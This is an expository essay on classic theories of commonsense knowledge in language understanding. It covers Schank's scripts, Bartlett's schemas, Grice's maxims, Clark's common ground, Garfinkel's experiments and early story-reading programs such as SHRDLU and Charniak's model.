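# Commonsense knowledge in language understanding: the classic accounts from schema theory and discourse research

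## What the view claims and where it came from

Commonsense knowledge is everyday knowledge about objects, people and events that nearly any adult in a community can be expected to have, for example, that food relieves hunger, that customers have to pay in shops, and that a dropped glass may break. Between the 1930s and the 1990s, a number of psychologists, linguists and computer scientists argued that people understand one another only because they bring a large stock of this knowledge to language, and that speakers and writers seldom state it.

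In *Language and Memory* (1980), the computer scientist Roger Schank reviewed ten years of work on programs that process English and recalled a two-line exchange that he thought any such program should handle. One person asks, "Do you want a piece of chocolate?" The other answers, "I just had an ice cream cone." Listeners take the answer to mean no, though it contains no refusal and doesn't mention chocolate.

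Schank asked what a program would have to add to understand that someone who is offered chocolate and replies that they just had an ice cream cone means "no." The question is an offer to hand over the chocolate. Chocolate is for eating, so whoever receives it can eat it, and eating it leads to some agreeable state, such as feeling full or happy. In the reply, "had" must mean "ate," though it means something else with ten dollars or with cancer. An ice cream cone is also food, eating it leads to much the same state as eating chocolate, and "just" places the eating so recently that the state has probably not worn off. The person is therefore being offered a state they are already in. To get from there to "no," the program also needs to know that people do not usually want a thing when they already have what it would give them. Schank's own diagram of wanting, transfer, eating and satisfaction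 does not spell out this last piece of knowledge.

Neither speaker states any of these steps, but the outcome depends on them. If the answer were "I just had a salad", the listener would be much less sure of a refusal. The steps do not prove a refusal, since the second speaker could add "but I'd love some" without self-contradiction. An inference here is a conclusion that a listener, reader or program adds to the words, and it may be wrong. Schank defined inference more broadly, as fitting new information into a context that explains it and predicts what else follows.

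A listener could also reach "no" in Schank's example from the belief that people ration their sweets, and the exchange doesn't show which route the listener took. The example shows that the listener must bring some background knowledge, but Schank's particular chain of inferences is a hypothesis. Schank admitted that when he began he had no training in experiments and only his intuitions to rely on for psychological evidence.

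### Three claims that can come apart

The view that grew out of such examples is that the knowledge listeners bring is shared, tacit, and unstated. Nearly everyone in the community has it, people use it without noticing it or putting it into words, and speakers do not express it even though listeners need it to understand them.

These claims are easy to confuse, but none of them entails the others. Nearly every adult knows that a red light means stop, yet parents and driving instructors often say so. Two surgeons can leave most of an operation out of their talk about it and still understand each other, because they share knowledge that few people outside their profession have. Tacit knowledge can also be private. Schank and his long-time collaborator, the psychologist Robert Abelson, observed in *Knowledge and Memory* (1995) that people carry out thousands of personal routines without thought,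 such as pouring the morning orange juice, and that other people do not share these routines.

The claim that commonsense knowledge is shared would be weakened if adults of one community, questioned separately, gave different accounts of how ordinary events go or drew different conclusions from the same remark. The view's proponents conceded some of this from the start. In *Using Knowledge to Understand*, a short 1975 paper, Schank granted that a person who has never been to a football game will lack the knowledge needed to make sense of one, apart from what carries over from other games. Twenty years later, Schank and Abelson allowed that one person's knowledge of restaurants will not exactly match another's, although both people will expect to find forks without asking, unless the restaurant is Japanese. How much of this knowledge people share therefore depends on their experience.

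A longer example shows how much the view depends on the claim that commonsense knowledge is shared. In *What Kinds of Knowledge are Needed for Genuine Understanding?*, the computer scientist Lenhart Schubert imagines a man named Randy who learns that his cancer is terminal, stops chemotherapy and enters a hospice programme. To understand why, a reader has to know that chemotherapy causes suffering, that no treatment will add much to a terminal patient's life and that hospice care eases pain, among other things. The reader must also suppose that Randy knows these things, or they would not explain his choice. Schubert proposes that inferences which "jump out" at one person also jump out at anyone else with the same premises, so the reader uses the assumption of sharing as one more premise in understanding the story. He adds that the premises are common knowledge, "especially to cancer patients",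 which suggests that some readers will hold them more firmly than others.

Unstated knowledge can also be about one person. In another of Schank's examples, a man named John, furious with his wife, asks a friend for a knife. The friend refuses, and John begins, "I think I ought to". The friend expects a verb because of English grammar and something violent because of the quarrel. He may also wonder whether John is talking about violence in the hope that someone will stop him, and he draws on what he knows of John's character. That knowledge of John's character is also unstated, but it is not commonsense knowledge, because it belongs to John's friends.

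The claim that commonsense knowledge is tacit entered the field with the idea of a schema, a memory structure that holds what is typical of a kind of thing or situation and leaves the particulars open. A schema for an office includes a desk and a chair, but doesn't specify which desk or whose chair. The Cambridge psychologist Frederic Bartlett introduced the idea into the study of memory, describing it more loosely as "an active organization of past reactions, or of past experiences". In *The Nature and Functions of Schemas*, a close reading of Bartlett, Brewer and Nakamura (1984) show that he took schemas to be unconscious and entirely inaccessible to introspection.

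That claim is stronger than the view needs. Schank and Abelson say only that people act on their knowledge of familiar situations without being aware of using it, so people may still be able to describe a restaurant visit perfectly well when asked. Evidence against this weaker claim would have to show that people knowingly consult the knowledge at the moment of understanding. Bartlett found a little evidence of this kind. He collected his subjects' reports while they recalled stories and pictures, and concluded that their effort to fit new material to old knowledge was sometimes deliberate but more often unconscious.

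To call a piece of knowledge unstated is to claim that the words do not express it and that understanding requires it. Anyone can check the first claim by reading the words. The second is harder to establish, and it would be undermined if readers who lack the knowledge understood just as well, or if readers who have it never used it. Schank argued that nobody could work out step by step, just from being told that someone has entered a restaurant, that ordering and paying will follow. Speakers, he said, assume that the hearer knows the connection and "do not bother to mention it". A much bolder version of the view holds that the knowledge is also missing from what people say and write in general. Schank's exchange does not mention that chocolate is for eating, for example, but a children's book may well do so. Only a search through a large body of text could settle whether the bolder version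 is true.

### Knowledge of the world and knowledge of the language

The line between knowledge of a language and knowledge of the world seems easy to draw. A French speaker with no English may know that ice cream leaves people satisfied without knowing that "had" can mean "ate". Schank's first project relied on a similar distinction. He reasoned that because people translate easily between two languages, and in a sense think in neither, the mind must have a way of representing meaning that belongs to no language.

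Schank used sentences such as "I hit Fred on the nose" and "I hit Fred in the park" to show what his early programs lacked. The two have the same grammatical pattern, but the nose is the part of Fred that was hit, while the park is where the hitting happened. To tell the difference, a program needs information about where a person can be. Schank writes that earlier programs for analysing sentences were purely syntactic and had no good solution. His group then found itself adding more and more information. The representation of "I like books" had to include reading, and that of "I fear bears" had to include the harm the bears might do. Schank concluded that he had gone beyond language and out of linguistics, and when some linguists rejected his theory as a theory of language, he agreed that in one sense they were right.

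Jerry Hobbs, a researcher at SRI International in California, started from much the same observation but reached the opposite conclusion. In *World Knowledge and Word Meaning*, a paper from the second half of the 1980s, he flatly denied that linguistic knowledge can usefully be separated from world knowledge. His project, TACITUS, aimed to understand texts about mechanical devices and their failures, and one of its target words was "wear", as in "worn bearings". Wear is the gradual loss of small amounts of material from a surface because something rubs against it. To put even that definition in a form a program could use, Hobbs needed theories of material, force, change and granularity (the level of detail at which one describes a situation). The word's meaning became a small addition to a theory of the physical world. Since understanding and producing discourse take both kinds of knowledge,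 and TACITUS handled both in the same way, the only reason he could imagine for keeping them apart was to preserve the boundaries between academic disciplines.

Hobbs based this claim on a project he described as fairly new, with only a small number of words worked out. One program can store two kinds of knowledge in one format without making them the same kind, and the French speaker who knows ice cream but not the word "had" is still a counterexample of sorts. Hobbs does seem right about the middle ground between word meaning and world knowledge, which matters for the claim that knowledge goes unstated. In another of Schank's sentences, someone reports that John robbed the liquor store, and Schank thinks it appropriate to ask where John got his weapon. The speaker has left the weapon unstated only if it is part of what people know about robberies rather than part of the meaning of "rob".

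A rough test of whether something is part of a word's meaning or part of our knowledge of the world is whether one can deny it without contradiction. "He robbed the store without a weapon" makes sense, but "he robbed the store and took nothing" barely does, so taking something is part of the meaning of "rob", while using a weapon is something we know about robberies. The test is less certain for "wear", since people may disagree about whether a shirt ruined by sun and age, without any rubbing, is worn out. Anyone who counts how much a text leaves unstated has to decide such cases first, and those decisions will affect the count.

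### From Bartlett to Hobbs

Bartlett, an experimental psychologist, published *Remembering* in 1932. He drew on the errors people made when recalling stories and pictures, and he adapted the word "schema" from the neurologist Henry Head, who had used it for posture and movement. American psychologists mostly ignored the book, and one reviewer placed its experiments "outside the current of contemporary American research upon memory". Brewer and Nakamura attribute this neglect to conflicting assumptions about the mind. The dominant school thought the mind consisted of small elements and associations, with nothing active or purposive in it, whereas Bartlett's schemas were large, general and active. By the time he died, his leading students thought his schema theory had failed.

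Everyday knowledge meanwhile became a topic in artificial intelligence through work on logic. John McCarthy presented *Programs with Common Sense* in November 1958 at a symposium on the mechanisation of thought at the National Physical Laboratory in Teddington, England, and the proceedings appeared in 1959. The paper proposed an "advice taker", a program that people would instruct in declarative sentences as well as imperative ones, as McCarthy and Minsky put it in a progress report from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). People would give it facts and leave it to work out what to do. For McCarthy, a program had common sense if it could deduce for itself a wide enough range of the immediate consequences of what people told it and what it already knew. In his example, a man at his desk at home wants to get to the airport. For the program to conclude that he should walk to his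 car and drive, McCarthy had to write down that the desk and the car are at home, that one can walk about at home, and that one can drive within the county. The premises were logical formulas, and the program was not meant to understand English, but they give some idea of how much an ordinary adviser would leave unsaid.

According to Schank, artificial intelligence researchers did not consider natural language a serious part of their field until Terry Winograd's *Understanding Natural Language* (1972), which described SHRDLU, an MIT program that conversed about toy blocks. Marvin Minsky, who worked in the same MIT laboratory, proposed frames in *A Framework for Representing Knowledge* (1974). Frames are data structures for typical situations, with default values for unspecified details. Minsky presented them as a theory of seeing as much as of reading, and the paper was first published outside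 the laboratory in a book on computer vision. Schank and Abelson presented scripts, which are structures for routine sequences of events, in *Scripts, Plans and Knowledge* (1975), a paper for an international conference on artificial intelligence. They developed the idea fully in their book *Scripts, Plans, Goals, and Understanding* (1977), on how people and machines make sense of what they hear, see or are told.

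In 1975, papers in artificial intelligence, cognitive psychology, linguistics and the study of motor skill all argued for schemas, and Brewer and Nakamura note that every one of them cites Bartlett. These papers are not independent confirmations, since drafts of Minsky's paper had circulated widely beforehand, as Brewer and Nakamura also point out. Minsky placed his own basic idea in Bartlett's tradition and called it "not particularly original", and Schank introduced scripts as his group's version of Minsky's frames.

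The fields also differed over what would count as success. Minsky declined to draw a boundary between a theory of human thinking and a scheme for building an intelligent machine, and urged his colleagues to look for mechanisms that would work at all before asking which ones were necessary. A program that meets that standard shows one way understanding could work, but not that people understand in the same way. This difference became a problem for Schank when psychologists found that people confuse stories about dentist visits with stories about doctor visits, which separate scripts could not easily explain. He thought researchers in artificial intelligence had never run into the problem because their programs hardly remembered anything. His revised theory became the book *Dynamic Memory* (1982), a work of artificial intelligence that takes account of experiments on memory. Hobbs's "Granularity"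 (1985), on how people simplify the world by ignoring detail, came out of the more logical wing of the same field, closer in method to McCarthy than to Schank.

By then the programs were in difficulty. They could answer questions about short restaurant stories, fairy tales and reports of diplomatic visits, but according to Schubert, work then nearly stopped for decades because nobody could scale it up. The programs analyzed sentences inaccurately, and many of the formal notations could not express enough. The biggest problem was that there was no practical way to supply the knowledge. Schubert thought a program would need tens of millions of items, perhaps hundreds of millions.

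## Arguments from conversation: why speakers leave things out

The story-reading programs needed so many facts because people leave those facts out when they write for other people. The best-known explanation for this came from the philosopher H. P. Grice, who lectured on conversation at Harvard in 1967. Grice (1975) argued in *Logic and Conversation* that talk is usually a joint undertaking with a purpose that both parties accept. Even in a chat over the garden wall, each person takes an interest for a while in what interests the other. Each therefore expects the other to contribute what the purpose requires at that point, which Grice called the cooperative principle.

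### Saying enough and no more

Grice spelled out his cooperative principle in maxims. Speakers should say what they believe and have evidence for, keep to what is relevant, and be clear, brief and orderly. Under the maxim of quantity, which bears most directly on omission, they should also be as informative as the exchange requires, but no more so. Grice compared this with mending a car, where someone who needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four, rather than two or six.

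In one of Grice's examples, a driver standing beside a stalled car says, "I am out of petrol," and a passer-by answers, "There is a garage round the corner." The passer-by doesn't say that the garage is open or has petrol to sell, but his remark would be irrelevant unless he thought that it was, or at least might be, open with petrol to sell, so the driver can conclude that he thinks so. Grice called this kind of conclusion a conversational implicature, something a speaker conveys without saying it and the hearer can work out by assuming that the speaker is cooperating.

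Suppose a passer-by tells a driver who has run out of petrol that there is a garage round the corner, that it sells petrol, that cars run on petrol, and that the staff will sell it to anyone who pays. All of this is true, but the driver already knew everything except where the garage was, and he assumes that the passer-by could tell. Cooperative speakers don't say things without a reason, so he looks for one. He may wrongly conclude that he looks like a man who wouldn't pay, or that the garage has been turning people away. If he finds no such reason, he may feel insulted, thinking that the passer-by takes him for a fool.

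Grice saw that saying too much can mislead. If someone asks whether something is true, and the answer is that it is true, that it is certain, and that the evidence is such-and-such, the hearer may suspect that the matter is in dispute. The psychologist Herbert Clark recalls a public example in *Bridging* (1975). Richard Nixon said at a news conference, "I am not a crook." Presidents can normally leave that unsaid. By saying it, Nixon acknowledged publicly for the first time that he thought his audience was considering whether he was a crook.

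Grice was unsure whether he needed the second half of the maxim of quantity. He wrote that saying too much might only waste time, and that where it does mislead, the demand for relevance may be enough to explain why. If so, whether to leave out an obvious fact depends on the purpose of the talk. A driving instructor can tell a pupil that red means stop because the remark is relevant in a lesson, even though the pupil probably knows it already.

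Grice also wanted to show that following the maxims is reasonable and not just a habit people learn in childhood. He suggested that anyone who cares about giving and receiving information has an interest in conversations that are worthwhile only if both sides roughly keep to the maxims. He wasn't certain he could establish this, and was fairly sure he couldn't until he had a clearer notion of relevance. It is easier to justify leaving out the obvious, because telling people what they already know takes time and invites them to draw a wrong conclusion.

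### Marking something as already known

The driver hears a complete remark and then draws a conclusion from it. Often, though, a listener has to infer a missing link before a new sentence will connect to an earlier one at all. Clark called this inference bridging and explained it through the given-new contract, an idea he had developed with Susan Haviland.

English sentences mark some of their content as given and some as new. "It was Olivia who kissed Oscar" treats it as given that someone kissed Oscar and as new that Olivia did. In *Comprehension and the Given-New Contract*, Clark and Haviland (1977) describe an implicit agreement between speakers and listeners about this marking. The speaker marks as given only what they think the listener already knows or can work out, and marks as new what they think the listener doesn't yet know.

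In one of their examples, a speaker says, "Oscar had lipstick on his cheek. It was Olivia who kissed him." The listener separates the given part of the second sentence, that some person X kissed Oscar, from the new part, that X is Olivia. She then searches her memory for a kiss that the given part could refer to. If all she knows about Oscar comes from the first sentence, she finds lipstick and a cheek but no kiss. Because she trusts that the speaker expected her to find one, she looks for a link between the lipstick and a kiss. She knows that people who wear lipstick leave marks on what they kiss, so she assumes that the lipstick is there because someone kissed Oscar. She adds this kiss to her memory and can then identify the unknown person as Olivia.

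The speaker relies on the listener's knowledge of lipstick to convey that the kiss caused the mark. Clark and Haviland thought that conversation would become tedious and repetitive if speakers spelled out every such link.

Some links are easier to predict than others. After a sentence about entering or looking into a room, a speaker can go straight on to "the ceiling", because every room has one, or to "the windows", because most rooms do. Clark pointed out that a speaker can also mention "the chandeliers", though hardly anyone who hears of a room thinks of chandeliers. The listener needs to know only that a room can have chandeliers, and she learns from the word "the" that this one does. Listeners' conclusions can therefore include things they did not know beforehand.

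A listener could also keep adding links indefinitely. Clark's example is "Alex went to a party last night. He's going to get drunk again tonight." The listener could suppose that Alex gets drunk whenever he goes to a party. She could also suppose that he meets women at parties, that their high voices remind him of his mother, that thinking about her makes him angry, and that anger makes him drink. Clark proposed that listeners build the shortest bridge that fits what they know, and that speakers know this and can therefore count on them to build a particular one.

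Two years later, Clark and Haviland were less sure that there is always a single bridge. In their example, "Mavis liked Marvin very much. What he did was give her a diamond brooch," Marvin may have given her the brooch to win her affection, or because he already liked her. They accepted that different listeners will build different bridges, and blamed the ambiguity on an unskilful speaker. They could only guess how a listener chooses, and their guess was much like Clark's earlier rule. Neither paper explains how to measure the length of a bridge.

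Listeners seem to accept the given part of a sentence without checking it. In an experiment by Hornby that Clark and Haviland describe, people heard a sentence, saw a picture for a twentieth of a second, and judged whether the sentence was true of it. If the picture showed a girl petting a cat, "It is the boy who is petting the cat" had its mistake in the new part, and "It is the girl who is petting the dog" had its mistake in the given part. People missed 39 per cent of mistakes in the new part and 72 per cent of those in the given part. Clark and Haviland grant that Hornby had technically biased the experiment towards this result.

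A bridge can depend on particular facts rather than commonsense knowledge. In another example from Clark and Haviland, a speaker mentions the latest full moon and adds, "This time it was Maxine that Max killed." The remark baffles most people, but a listener who knows that Max is a werewolf understands it. The speaker may use it only if he is certain that the listener knows this, and that kind of certainty is hard to define.

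### How people know what they share

The philosopher Robert Stalnaker used the term *common ground* for what speakers presuppose in conversation, meaning what they take each other to know and also take to be mutually known. *Definite reference and mutual knowledge* (Clark and Marshall, 1981) uses a series of short scenarios to show why conversation needs the second condition, mutual knowledge.

One morning Ann and Bob read in the early edition of the newspaper that the Roxy is showing *A Day at the Races* that night. Bob later sees in the late edition that the film has been corrected to *Monkey Business*, and he circles the correction in red. Ann then sees the correction and recognises his circle, but Bob has no way of knowing that she has seen it. She asks him, "Have you ever seen the movie showing at the Roxy tonight?" and means *Monkey Business*. Bob will probably take her to mean *A Day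 at the Races*, because he thinks she still believes the early edition. Her question can be misunderstood even though both of them know which film is showing and Ann knows that Bob knows.

To be safe, Ann must also know that Bob knows that she knows. Clark and Marshall then construct a story in which even that is not enough, then another, and show that the series has no end. If Ann had to check every step, and each check took a little time, she would never finish asking her question, yet people ask such questions in a few seconds.

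Perhaps people check only the first few steps of what each knows about the other's knowledge. Clark and Marshall thought this might happen now and then, but doubted that it was the normal method. They wrote that a thought with more than four such layers "can be obliterated by one glass of decent sherry". Children of six to eight also seem to use "the" appropriately much of the time, but in one study no more than half of the twelve-year-olds could describe a cartoon in which one person thinks about what another person thinks about them.

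Their preferred answer came from the philosopher David Lewis's 1969 book about conventions. Suppose that Ann and Bob sit at a table with a candle between them, and each sees the other looking at it. Ann has to assume only that Bob is paying attention at the same time as she is, and that he is rational enough to draw the conclusions she would draw in his place. Every step in the series then follows. He knows that the candle is there, he can tell that she knows, he can tell that she can tell that he knows, and so on. Ann doesn't have to go through the steps, because the scene gives her grounds for all of them. Lewis described the series as "a chain of implications, not of steps in anyone's actual reasoning" (quoted in Clark 1996, in the chapter "Common ground" of *Using Language*).

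Mentioning something can make it known to both speaker and listener, much as seeing it together would. If Ann tells Bob that she bought a candle yesterday, and he understands her, she can then say that the wick had broken off, even though she has not mentioned a wick before and they may never have looked at one together. Clark and Marshall explained this by membership of a community. If Ann and Bob mutually know that they belong to the same community, and each assumes that everyone in it knows that candles have wicks, then each can treat the wick as known to both.

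One premise of this argument is that commonsense knowledge is shared. Ann has to assume that everyone in the community knows about wicks, but Clark and Marshall do not show that everyone does. They concede that communities have no sharp boundaries and that Ann will be surer of some facts than of others.

In *Using Language*, Clark called knowledge of this kind communal common ground. People infer it from each other's membership in groups such as New Zealanders or eye doctors. Personal common ground comes from what particular people have seen, done or said together, and it distinguishes friends from strangers. Commonsense knowledge is then the broadest kind of communal common ground. Clark thought that people everywhere take certain things for granted in one another, such as that objects fall, that living things need food and water, and that people live in groups and exchange goods. He cited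 no survey to support the list, and he admitted that he may be wrong when he takes these things for granted in a stranger.

Speakers adjust what they say to the group they think a listener belongs to. When a Harvard student with a local accent asked pedestrians in Boston the way to a nearby department store, they gave him brief directions. When he added that he was from out of town, or put on a rural Missouri accent, the directions were more elaborate and included more landmarks. People can also be good judges of what others know. In another study that Clark reports, Fussell and Krauss asked Columbia students to estimate how well their fellow students could identify fifteen public figures from pictures. The estimates correlated 0.95 with the proportion who could name each one, which ranged from 93 per cent for Woody Allen to zero for the financier T. Boone Pickens. But the students also showed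 a bias, since those who could name General Alexander Haig thought him much better known than the others did.

These studies of famous faces and street directions show that speakers keep track of differences between groups, but they don't test the knowledge that speakers expect every adult to have, such as that candles have wicks.

### Garfinkel's two columns

The sociologist Harold Garfinkel had students record what people left unsaid in real conversations. On the left side of a sheet, the students wrote what people had actually said, and on the right side, what they and their partners had understood they were talking about. Garfinkel described the exercise in *Studies in the routine grounds of everyday activities* (1964) and again in *Studies in Ethnomethodology* (1967).

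One student reported a conversation with his wife. He told her that Dana had managed to put a penny in a parking meter that day without anyone picking him up. She asked, "Did you take him to the record store?" He said no, he had taken him to the shoe repair shop. She asked what for, and he said he had bought new shoe laces. She told him that his loafers badly needed new heels.

The right side of the sheet explains how her question follows from his news. The husband had been bringing Dana, their four-year-old son, home from nursery school. If Dana put a penny in a meter, the husband must have stopped somewhere with the boy in the car. The wife knew that he had been to the record store either on the way to the school or on the way back, and she wanted to know which. He had gone there before he picked up Dana and had stopped at the shoe repair shop on the way home. The laces were for his brown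 oxfords. He had broken a lace a few days earlier and expected her to remember it.

The student and his wife spoke fewer than fifty words, and he needed more than two hundred to explain them. Almost everything he added is personal common ground. Even when writing out what they had understood, he left out the commonsense knowledge, such as that a meter takes money for parking, that children grow, and that a shoe is hard to wear without a lace. This fits the claim that people use such knowledge without noticing, though he may have thought that his teacher didn't need to be told.

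Garfinkel also had students insist that friends and acquaintances clarify their ordinary remarks, without showing that the request was unusual. Twenty-three students reported twenty-five encounters. When a woman in a car pool mentioned that she had had a flat tyre, the student asked what she meant. She seemed stunned briefly, then replied with hostility that a flat tyre is a flat tyre. A man who had waved and asked "How are you?" went red in the face when the student asked whether he meant health, money or peace of mind. Another person protested, "Everyone understands my statements and you should be no exception!"

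Garfinkel concluded that people feel entitled to be understood without explaining themselves, and that they act at once to put things right when someone refuses to go along. Grice's account covers the trouble speakers cause by explaining too much, but in these encounters listeners caused it by asking for too much explanation. Garfinkel printed typical excerpts and did not count how many of the encounters ended badly. People may also have been angry partly because they suspected mockery, since their friends were behaving out of character (one asked, "We never talk this way, do we?").

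He drew a stronger conclusion from the two-column sheets, that common understanding cannot consist of a measured amount of shared agreement. His main reason was that understanding develops over time. People in a conversation wait for later remarks to learn what earlier ones were about, and the same words mean different things depending on who is talking and what has gone before. He contrasted this with a listener selecting the right meaning from entries on a memory drum, an early form of computer storage.

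Garfinkel's point about time is not an objection to Clark's account. Clark treats common ground as a sum of things that people take to be mutually known, which can look like the view Garfinkel rejected, but this sum grows with every utterance. Clark and Brennan (1991) write in *Grounding in communication* that people must update it "moment by moment", and Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) accept that many utterances are only partly understood until later exchanges correct or amplify them. The story of the Roxy also lends Garfinkel some support. Ann and Bob agree completely about which film is showing, but Bob can still misunderstand her question, so the amount of agreement does not settle whether people understand each other.

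These accounts differ more seriously over whether a listener always has something definite to recover. In *Bridging*, the speaker has one link in mind and the listener has to find it. But when the husband of one of Garfinkel's students said he was tired, she asked whether he meant physically, mentally or just bored, and he answered, "I don't know, I guess physically, mainly." He seems not to have meant any of the three in particular until she asked, and his remark would have been clear enough without the answer. Grice allowed for such cases, since he thought that what a speaker implies can be indeterminate when several explanations of the remark are possible. Clark's rule of the shortest bridge fits them less well.

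Garfinkel's conclusion is plausible for the understanding of a particular remark, but it doesn't extend to the knowledge people bring to the remark. A researcher could ask the adults of a community separately whether laces break or meters take money, and count the answers, much as Fussell and Krauss counted the students who could name a face. The parking-meter conversation doesn't show that such a count is impossible or what its result would be.

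The sheets also don't show how much speakers leave out, because the exercise gave the student no rule for when to stop. He stopped after about two hundred words, but could have written much more about meters, money and growing children. Grice and Clark explain why it is rational to omit what a listener can easily supply, but their explanation applies equally to ten facts or ten thousand, so it doesn't establish the amount either.

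Arguments from conversation leave open what happens in the listener's mind. Grice required only that a hearer be able to work out an implicature by argument, and he allowed that in practice she may grasp it intuitively. Clark and Haviland proposed a process with steps in a fixed order and extra work whenever the listener has to infer a missing link. Testing this required timing readers, who took longer over sentences that needed such an inference.

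## Evidence from early programs that read stories

A program has only the knowledge its builders give it and what it can infer from that, so its mistakes are informative. If a program with a full dictionary and a good grammar misreads a sentence that any adult understands, the adult must be using some other knowledge. The builders can guess what it is, add it, and try the sentence again. If the program then reads the sentence correctly, its knowledge is sufficient for that sentence, though not necessarily the same knowledge that people use.

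### The box in the pen

An early argument of this kind came from Bar-Hillel, a logician who had surveyed the machine translation projects of the time. In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960), he asked how a program would translate "The box was in the pen" in a passage where Little John has been looking for his toy box, finds it, and is very happy. He allowed "pen" only two meanings, a writing tool and an enclosure where small children play. English readers choose the enclosure without thinking. He argued that they can do so because they know roughly how big toy boxes, playpens and writing pens are. No translation program then contained that information.

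In 1949 the mathematician Warren Weaver suggested that a program could determine the meaning of an ambiguous word by looking at enough of the words around it. Bar-Hillel replied that more surrounding text is enough only for an intelligent reader. The passage about John has plenty of context but no information about size.

Bar-Hillel's colleagues asked why nobody could give the machine the missing knowledge. He answered that it would need a universal encyclopedia, an idea he called "utterly chimerical". People know, in a sense, infinitely many facts. For example, anyone who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. People can't have stored all these facts, so they must work them out when they need them. Unstated knowledge therefore includes conclusions that the reader has never drawn before, and no list could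 contain it all.

Bar-Hillel went further and wrongly claimed that no imaginable program could pick the right meaning of "pen". Language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word or word fragment, now translate the sentence correctly.

Margaret Masterman, who worked on translation at the Cambridge Language Research Unit, objected to Bar-Hillel's example itself. *Fictitious Sentences in Language* (Masterman, 1959) answered a version of his argument that he had circulated the year before his article appeared. She reported that ordinary English speakers did not understand the example sentence when they heard it. She argued that a fair counter-example would have to be understandable to people and come from a real text, with the neighbouring paragraphs included.

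Masterman also wrote a longer passage around the sentence, in the voice of a pompous child psychiatrist. In it, a mother puts her son's toy box in his play-pen so that she won't trip over it. A program that looked for the most frequent words in this passage would find both "pen" and "play-pen", and could translate "pen" as "play-pen" without any information about size. Masterman broke her own rule by inventing the passage. She had tried to get someone else to write it, but her colleagues told her to do it herself.

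Despite her objection, people still need knowledge of size to understand Bar-Hillel's short version, if they do understand it. But the objection does show that the surrounding text can supply what a sentence leaves out. Finding out how often the whole text leaves out the necessary knowledge requires examining real texts, and Bar-Hillel admitted that he had no idea how often sentences like his occur. He was ready to believe that some scientific articles contain none.

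### Toy blocks and city councilmen

Terry Winograd's program SHRDLU tested the same idea. Winograd based it on the belief that a computer can't deal reasonably with language unless it can "understand" the subject under discussion (*Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program*, 1971). Nobody could give a program all the knowledge a person brings to a conversation, so he picked "a tiny bit of the world" to talk about and gave the program detailed knowledge of that (*A Procedural Model of Language Understanding*, 1973).

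The tiny world was a simulated table with a box, some coloured blocks and pyramids, and a robot arm, shown on a television screen. A person typed commands and questions, and the program took ten or fifteen seconds on average to respond. When the person typed "pick up a big red block", the program first moved a green block off the red one. When told to grasp "the pyramid", it replied that it didn't understand which one, since there were three. After a later exchange about the contents of the box, which included a blue pyramid, it took "the pyramid" to mean that one. When asked several times in a row why it had done something, it traced each step back to a larger task until it answered "because you asked me to".

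The program's handling of the command "put the blue pyramid on the block in the box" shows how the small world supplied the background. Grammatically, the blue pyramid could already be on a block and have to go into the box, or it could have to go onto a block that is already in the box. The program first grouped "the blue pyramid on the block" as one object and looked for it in its description of the scene. It found no such pyramid, so it tried the other grouping, which fitted. A person would settle the matter in much the same way, and would need to see the table to do so.

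Because the program's world was so small, the description of the scene and the rules for moving things covered nearly everything a speaker was likely to leave out. The program was more limited with words that depend on wider knowledge of the world, such as "own". A user could type that they owned the blue pyramid and all the blocks that weren't red, but nothing that supported a pyramid. The program could then work out that they owned two things in the box. But its world didn't include buying, lending or stealing, so it had only a small part of what people know about owning things.

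Winograd's best-known example, from *Understanding Natural Language* (1972), is about a city council rather than the world of blocks. He compared "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence" with the same sentence using "advocated" in place of "feared". "They" means the councilmen in the first sentence and the demonstrators in the second. The two sentences have the same grammar, and both groups are people, so neither syntax nor a rule about what kind of thing "they" can refer to will identify the right group. The reader has to know that councils refuse permits to prevent trouble, and that someone who fears violence has a reason to refuse, whereas someone who advocates it gives others a reason. Such pairs later became known as Winograd schemas and formed the basis of a test for machines.

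Winograd pointed out that a translator into French might have to work out who "they" refers to, because French has masculine and feminine forms of the word. In his 1970 thesis version, the people who asked for the permit were women.

In another of Winograd's examples, what "it" refers to depends on the speaker's purpose. Someone says, "I dropped a bottle of Coke on the table and it broke." If they have just asked for the tool box, the table broke, because nothing in a tool box will mend a bottle. If they have asked for the furniture polish, the bottle broke, because people polish a table after a spill but not when it is in pieces. The speaker might instead have mended a broken table and now want polish to hide the marks, but Winograd thought they would then almost surely have mentioned the repair. His reasoning agrees with Grice's account of conversation, in which speakers leave out only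 what they can expect the listener to supply.

SHRDLU could use very little commonsense knowledge to interpret what people typed. If a person could answer their own question from what they had already typed, the program looked for another meaning. Winograd said that such rules covered only "the tiniest bit" of the relevant knowledge. He soon stopped work on SHRDLU and began a new system based on different principles.

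### Piggy banks and birthday presents

Stories for young children use simple sentences, but they take place in the everyday world. Charniak (1972), in *Toward A Model Of Children's Story Comprehension*, asked how a person answers questions about them. In one example, Janet wants Jack's paints. She looks at the picture he is painting and tells him that the paints make it look funny. A reader asked why she said this would probably answer that she hoped Jack would give up the paints. To reach that answer, the reader has to know, without being told, that people part more easily with things they think badly of, and that someone who wants a thing may criticize it for that reason.

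Charniak proposed a model that raises and answers questions about a story as it reads. *Infants in Children Stories*, a later MIT report that applied the model to stories about babies, describes its two kinds of routine. Base routines hold general knowledge of the world. Demons hold information that depends on the context and help the program form expectations about what will come later in the story. For example, a mention of rain could set up a demon that waits for someone to go outdoors and then concludes that this person will get wet.

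In another of Charniak's stories, Penny and Janet are buying a birthday present for Jack. Janet chooses a toy, and Penny warns her that Jack already has one and will make her take it back. Penny has just mentioned the toy Jack owns, but "it" means the one Janet is about to buy. Readers know that people return unwanted presents to the shop but seldom return toys they have had for some time. Charniak also wrote down what a reader would need to know about piggy banks, such as that they hold coins and that people shake them to get the coins out.

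Minsky used a similar story in his paper on frames. Jane is invited to Jack's birthday party and wonders whether he would like a kite. She goes to her room and shakes her piggy bank, which makes no sound. Readers conclude that Jane has no money for a present, though the story mentions neither money nor a present.

Minsky thought that most theories in artificial intelligence and psychology broke knowledge into pieces that were too small and too loosely connected to explain how well commonsense thought works. A frame is a larger piece, with top levels that hold what is always true of a situation and lower levels that have slots for the particulars. Each slot can set conditions on what may fill it, and usually has a default value that stands until the story supplies another. A frame also includes what is likely to happen next and what to do if it doesn't.

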